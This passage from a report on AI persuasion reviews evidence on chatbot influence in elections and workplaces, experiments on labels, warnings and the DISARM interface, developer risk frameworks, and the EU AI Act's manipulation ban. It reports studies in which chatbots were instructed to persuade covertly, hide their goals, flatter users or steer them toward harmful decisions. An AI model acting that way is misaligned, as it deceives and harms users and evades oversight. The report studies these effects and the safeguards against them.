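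The explanation is convincing and agrees with the experiment on basic income. The evidence from the election is much weaker. Republicans might have lost by more without their advertisements, and parties often spend most where they expect trouble. Pollsters also miss by several points for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as misjudging who will vote. An equally bad argument could support the opposite conclusion, since Democrats such as Parsi used chatbots and Democrats beat their polls. And if AI had changed minds in September, the October polls would already have included the change, so there would have been no late swing.

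A texting campaign could have little effect even if its chatbot were very persuasive, because few people reply. For a rough calculation, suppose a campaign contacts 100,000 people and 1.7% reply, as in the case that Tadepalli cites, which gives 1,700 conversations. If each were as effective as the open conversation about basic income, which shifted answers by 21 percentage points, the campaign would gain 1,700 × 0.21 = 357 changed answers. This is 0.36% of the people contacted, far too few for an ordinary poll to detect.

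The true number would probably be lower. The 21 points come from paid participants who had just finished discussing a policy on which few Americans have firm views. Some voters reply to a campaign only to tell it to stop. If only the 10–20% who stayed for an hour were persuadable, between 36 and 71 people would change their answers. Votes for a candidate are also harder to change than opinions about a policy. In the American presidential experiment, about one participant in 25 changed their voting intention. At that rate, 68 of the 1,700 would change theirs.

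The covert chatbot's 1-point effect is an average over everyone who used it, including those who never heard the argument, so 100,000 users would give about 1,000 changed answers. That is nearly three times as many as the texting campaign, although the effect on each person is about a twentieth as large. The estimate is very uncertain, because its margin of error includes zero and the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. But it shows how weak influence over each user can add up. A chatbot company already has its users' attention and can change the chatbot's instructions for all of them at once, whereas a campaign has to win each voter's attention separately.

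A different problem with the record of foreign propaganda is that it contains only the campaigns someone discovered. OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models. In *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), OpenAI reported that a Russian group it had exposed a year earlier was back and was making videos with other companies' AI tools. A campaign that used open models on its own computers might never appear in these reports. Tadepalli also relies on the first report, from 2024, although the level-five case came out a month before his essay. That case makes it harder to call all such campaigns weak, even if AI did little of the work.

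His appeal to personal experience has the same weakness. He doubts that anyone has ever changed their mind because of a post from an anonymous account that sounded like a chatbot, but people would recognise only the clumsy posts. A reader who found a comment sensible would have no reason to suspect a machine. Similarly, the podcast speakers who picked up words ChatGPT often uses may not have known where they got them.

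None of this is evidence that successful covert campaigns exist, and the mere possibility of unseen influence is not a reason to believe in it. Outsiders can check for some kinds of covert influence. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can persuade people only through what it writes, so auditors who send it the same questions every week could notice if the answers began to favour one side. These checks would work less well if the operator gave the chatbot different instructions for different users, as the researchers themselves did.

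The records make it unlikely that AI shifted the electorate by anything close to the roughly ten points seen in laboratory conversations, since a one-sided change that large would be hard to miss. They can't rule out a shift of half a point, which could decide a close race. They also don't cover personal advice, shopping or help with writing, where people come to the chatbot with a question of their own. Tadepalli explicitly limits his claim to political and social media persuasion.

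### Evidence on hierarchies

Field evidence on social hierarchies is even scarcer. There seems to be no study showing that AI-generated language has caused a lasting change in the gaps between groups in pay, promotion or respect.

The hiring studies on corrected résumés and on Freelancer.com applications provide the closest evidence, but neither shows whether a gap between social groups widened or narrowed. The podcast study tracked word use over several years, but a word can spread without changing anyone's status.

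The experiment on basic income wasn't designed to compare social groups, and its sample would make that difficult. Voter records list race only for the participants from Florida. Of the Floridians who completed the final survey, about 6% were Black, compared with 12% of the state's registered voters. The whole sample was also more politically engaged than the electorate.

Small samples also make it hard to detect differences between groups of users. With 2,566 people in the final survey, the margin of error was already as large as the covert effect. Comparing the effect between two halves of the sample would roughly double that margin, because each half has fewer people and the errors of both add to the uncertainty. The covert effect was nearly three times as large among people who trusted the chatbot as among those who didn't (0.060 versus 0.021 standard deviations), but even this difference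 could easily be due to chance. An experiment to compare rich and poor users, or speakers of two varieties of English, would need many times more people.

The records contain somewhat more evidence about who can use these tools. One party spent the most on AI advertisements, but Parsi, an outsider with little chance of winning, could also afford a chatbot that talks to thousands of voters. Cheap tools may therefore help weak campaigns as well as strong ones, though the low reply rate limits both. Only the company that runs a popular chatbot, or someone who can put pressure on that company, can give it hidden instructions.

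Covert campaigns could also harm the groups they impersonate. Once people learn that fake accounts have posed as Chinese immigrants, they may be quicker to dismiss real Chinese immigrants who criticise American policy. This would lower the immigrants' standing even if the fake posts persuaded nobody, and measures of reach such as the Breakout Scale can't detect it. Researchers could test for this effect by showing people the same post from an immigrant, with or without a news report about the fake accounts, and asking how much they believe the writer.

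A large employer could provide better evidence on the workplace by introducing an AI writing tool one office at a time, in random order. Researchers could then compare promotions between groups in offices with the tool and offices still waiting for it. They would need several years of data, and the employer would probably replace the model more than once in that time.

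## What labels, model rules and laws achieve

Lawmakers and AI companies have adopted safeguards against manipulation without waiting for better field evidence, and researchers have tested several of them. Labelling text as AI-generated barely reduces its influence. Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them can halve its influence in political conversations, but similar warnings have not reduced the effect of flattery. The European Union (EU) bans AI systems that manipulate people into significant harm, so the ban is unlikely to cover a polite, slightly biased chatbot.

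### Labelling text as AI-generated

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. On average, the message raised support by 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of just under two points either way. Of the participants who saw the AI label, 95% believed it.

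EU law has required companies since August 2026 to tell people when they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this kind of disclosure in the week before the rule took effect. They had 1,500 UK adults chat with an AI that argued for one of 60 policies, and presented the conversation to everyone as outreach from a campaign. They told the chatbot to persuade with facts and to hide that it was trying to persuade. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw the EU's label for AI-generated content.

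The label probably failed because it told people what they already knew. In every group, 98% or 99% of participants said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, and 30% of those without a label falsely remembered seeing one. Readers of a social media feed have fewer clues about who wrote a message. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, only 31% of the people who saw no author guessed that an AI had written the message. But learning that an AI wrote it made no difference to people's opinions either, so not knowing the author doesn't seem to be what makes such messages persuasive.

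### Disclosing what a chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, and support rose by only 6.3 points. These participants argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they didn't leave early. The instructions revealed the chatbot's position, its method and the order to hide its goal, so the experiment can't show which of these made people wary. An honest campaign wouldn't order its chatbot to hide its goal, so disclosing the instructions might reduce its persuasive effect less.

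A vaguer warning also helps. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before a political conversation with a chatbot, some participants read that people can instruct language models to persuade and that the models may emphasise one side. Warnings reduced the change in participants' views by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. The reduction was modest in absolute terms, at 1.8 points in the experiment on housing and a little over 3 points in the one on 15 other political questions. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference.

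Flattery seems harder to warn against. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real conflict they had been in. The chatbot was instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some people saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw a version adding that this can damage relationships. Both banners lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but neither reliably changed how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. The study can't rule out that the banners made people feel slightly less right, by up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

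These banners, like the warnings about slanted autocomplete, may have failed because people do not see flattery or a half-finished sentence as an argument they can discount. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, and their banners did not change that feeling. Vagueness is a less likely explanation, since Orchinik and Rand's warning was just as general. But the experiments used different models and measured different things. A direct test would give the same people both kinds of conversation.

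Even where disclosing a chatbot's purpose works, it deals with hidden influence and not with pressure, such as a guilt trip.

### Marking tactics as they appear

A more detailed disclosure might help with pressure too. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, published in October 2026, tests DISARM, a chat interface that marks manipulative tactics during a conversation. Researchers gave a Gemini chatbot harmful hidden goals, such as nudging people who asked about managing their money towards risky decisions. They then had 488 Americans ask it for advice on one of eight topics. About half used an ordinary chat window, and the others used DISARM, which worked as follows:

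1. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned that it could be manipulative and tagged any earlier replies that had used a tactic.
2. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply classed the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social.
3. If the user clicked on a reply, DISARM highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might work and identified the hidden goal it might serve.
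4. A summary in the style of a nutrition label listed the tactics and goals so far and the share of replies affected.

Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal in the ordinary window and 3.3 points with DISARM. The difference is 12 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. People who used DISARM also rated the advice as more biased and the chatbot as less ethical.

Fewer than 5% of their messages challenged the chatbot's motives, and 41% contained no resistance, although these figures seem to include messages sent before the first warning. People can apparently discount advice while talking politely with the adviser.

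DISARM's main weakness is that it displayed the tactic and goal the chatbot had chosen before each reply, rather than detecting them itself. The researchers had first tried to identify tactics from the text alone, but an AI classifier agreed with human raters barely more often than chance, and the two raters agreed only moderately with each other. DISARM therefore couldn't protect users of a commercial chatbot without the company's help, and a company that secretly steers its chatbot is unlikely to help.

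The experiment also had no group that received only a plain warning, so it can't show whether the tags and explanations had any effect beyond telling people that the chatbot was manipulative. No one used DISARM with an honest chatbot either. A working version would sometimes flag good advice by mistake, and we don't know how often people would then reject it.

### What developers do

Developers can try to prevent manipulation in the model itself, so that users would not have to spot it. They have disagreed about how to classify the risk. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers tracked in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the severe risks the company tests for, and left the subject to its usage policies and rules for model behaviour. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

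Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, includes manipulation in its risk reports. The February 2026 edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), assesses it alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and self-replication, and finds that recent reasoning models are considerably more capable of manipulation than earlier ones. It also proposes a training method that reduced shifts in opinion by up to 62% without making the model less capable.

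That figure comes from tests in which models tried to persuade other models, and the method appears to make a model harder to persuade. That resistance could stop users from talking a chatbot into something harmful, but the tests don't show that the chatbot would manipulate people less.

The experiments on conspiracy theories and manipulative tactics are better evidence of what developers' training achieves, and their results are mixed. GPT-5.2 mostly resisted harmful instructions that other models followed, while Gemini seldom manipulated people when its task was to help but readily did so when told to. Training therefore seems better at shaping a model's default behaviour than at stopping an operator from overriding it.

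Rules about wording also cover only some kinds of manipulation, since a ban on false statements doesn't stop a model from misleading people with selected true ones. If manipulation is indifference to reasons, as Klenk argues, preventing it would require a company to change how it selects replies and stop rewarding them merely because they sell products or please users.

### The EU's ban, element by element

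Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Two days later, the European Commission published non-binding guidelines that explain how it interprets each of the ban's conditions. The ban applies only if a company has put the system on the market or into use and three further conditions all hold.

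The system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques include images shown too briefly to notice. Manipulative ones typically exploit biases or weaknesses, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. Despite the word "purposefully", nobody has to intend the manipulation. The Commission includes systems that learn manipulative techniques from training data or human feedback, which brings the law closer to Klenk's account than to those that require intent. The Commission exempts incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

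The technique must also materially distort behaviour, which means that it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.

Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can fall on someone other than the user. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. In one of its examples, a well-being chatbot pushes users to exercise without rest or water, which could give some of them heart attacks. The ban would apply even if the provider did not intend this.

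A related rule bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. It applies only if the case also involves distorted behaviour and significant harm. The rule doesn't cover loneliness, because anyone can experience it, but the main ban could still cover exploiting it.

Companies that break either rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission said in a press release that its enforcement powers and those of national authorities would begin to apply on 2 August 2026.

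### Would the ban cover a polite, biased chatbot?

Suppose that the shop's secretly steered chatbot and the chatbot that drafts performance reviews both operate in the EU. The second has a slight bias towards men, which it learned from its training text. The verdicts below are an informal reading of the guidelines, and a regulator would have to examine each case.

| Condition | Shop's chatbot | Performance-review chatbot |
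|---|---|---|
| On the market or in use | Yes | Yes |
| Prohibited technique | Probably, since it misleads by omission | Probably not, since the bias is incidental |
| Material distortion of behaviour | Perhaps, since the customer would have bought the rival | Probably not, if the slant is slight |
| Significant harm | No, since she loses $60 | Possibly, for a woman who loses a promotion |

The shop's chatbot would probably fall outside the ban because the harm is too small, although it counts as manipulation under most of the philosophical accounts. The Act addresses manipulation that has serious consequences, so damage to someone's reasoning isn't enough by itself. EU consumer law might suit this case better because it has no threshold of significant harm. The Commission notes that under this law even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision.

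The review chatbot comes closest to meeting the condition that the shop's chatbot clearly fails. A lost promotion is a financial harm, and the law counts harm to people who never used the system. But the chatbot doesn't try to change the manager's mind, and a few lukewarm adjectives hardly prevent an informed decision. It would also be hard to prove that the wording kept a particular woman from being promoted.

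The companion rule wouldn't help her either, because gender isn't one of its listed vulnerabilities. It could apply to a bias against poor people or ethnic minorities, but the Commission says that unintended bias from training data shouldn't automatically count as exploitation. It may count if the provider knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against such a group, can expect significant harm and does nothing to correct the bias. An audit could therefore matter legally as well as scientifically, because a company that has seen the results can't claim it didn't know about the bias.

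Disclosure is a poor remedy for unequal treatment, because a notice that the chatbot may underrate women wouldn't tell a manager how much to correct any one review. Equality law and rules for AI in employment address the problem more directly. But according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, the EU has postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems such as employment screening from August 2026 to December 2027.

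### Who has to disclose what

The Act's disclosure duties, in Article 50, took effect on schedule. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, explains that national authorities can enforce them across the EU. According to FEDIL's *AI Act update*, providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. AI-generated text must also carry a machine-readable mark, though systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

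The law firm COBALT says that organisations must disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The compliance software company Usercentrics says that text is exempt if a person reviews it before publication.

These duties do not affect most hidden co-writing. The woman who accepts a finished reply to an old colleague is sending a private message, so he will probably see no notice, and he will not see a machine-readable mark unless his email program displays it. A business that runs automated accounts may have to identify them as AI, but people who already use stolen photographs to hide their identity are unlikely to comply.

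Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires chatbots to be identified as AI, but this kind of notice made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. It doesn't require disclosure of a chatbot's hidden instructions, which worked in the experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's law on political advertising, which doesn't cover chatbots. That law requires advertisers to name their sponsors and, when they use personal data for targeting, to explain how they choose whom to reach.

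### The cost to legitimate persuasion

Disclosing intent can weaken good arguments as well as bad ones. A health agency that uses a chatbot to explain a vaccine also wants to persuade people, and a warning about that intent might make the chatbot much less persuasive even if every claim were accurate and relevant. Orchinik and Rand didn't test their warning on beneficial persuasion, such as talking someone out of a conspiracy theory. Reassuringly, the warning didn't significantly reduce general trust in AI, but people could still trust AI in general and dismiss a sound argument.

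Reading a chatbot's instructions may also turn people against the organisation behind it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants who read the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Some of this reaction may be fair, because the instructions said to conceal the goal.

Stricter model rules would have similar drawbacks. A rule against arguing for any position would stop a chatbot from manipulating voters, but also from helping a small charity write an appeal or showing a student the best case for the other side.

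The EU tries to limit such drawbacks by not restricting lawful persuasion, including ordinary advertising. The Commission would even permit a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the health benefits outweigh temporary discomfort. Someone who objects to manipulation because it treats people like machines would find that hard to accept.

A duty to disclose intent would also work only if the disclosures were honest. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that they should be binding and open to audit. A campaign that described its chatbot truthfully could lose half its influence, and without these requirements it could avoid that loss by lying.
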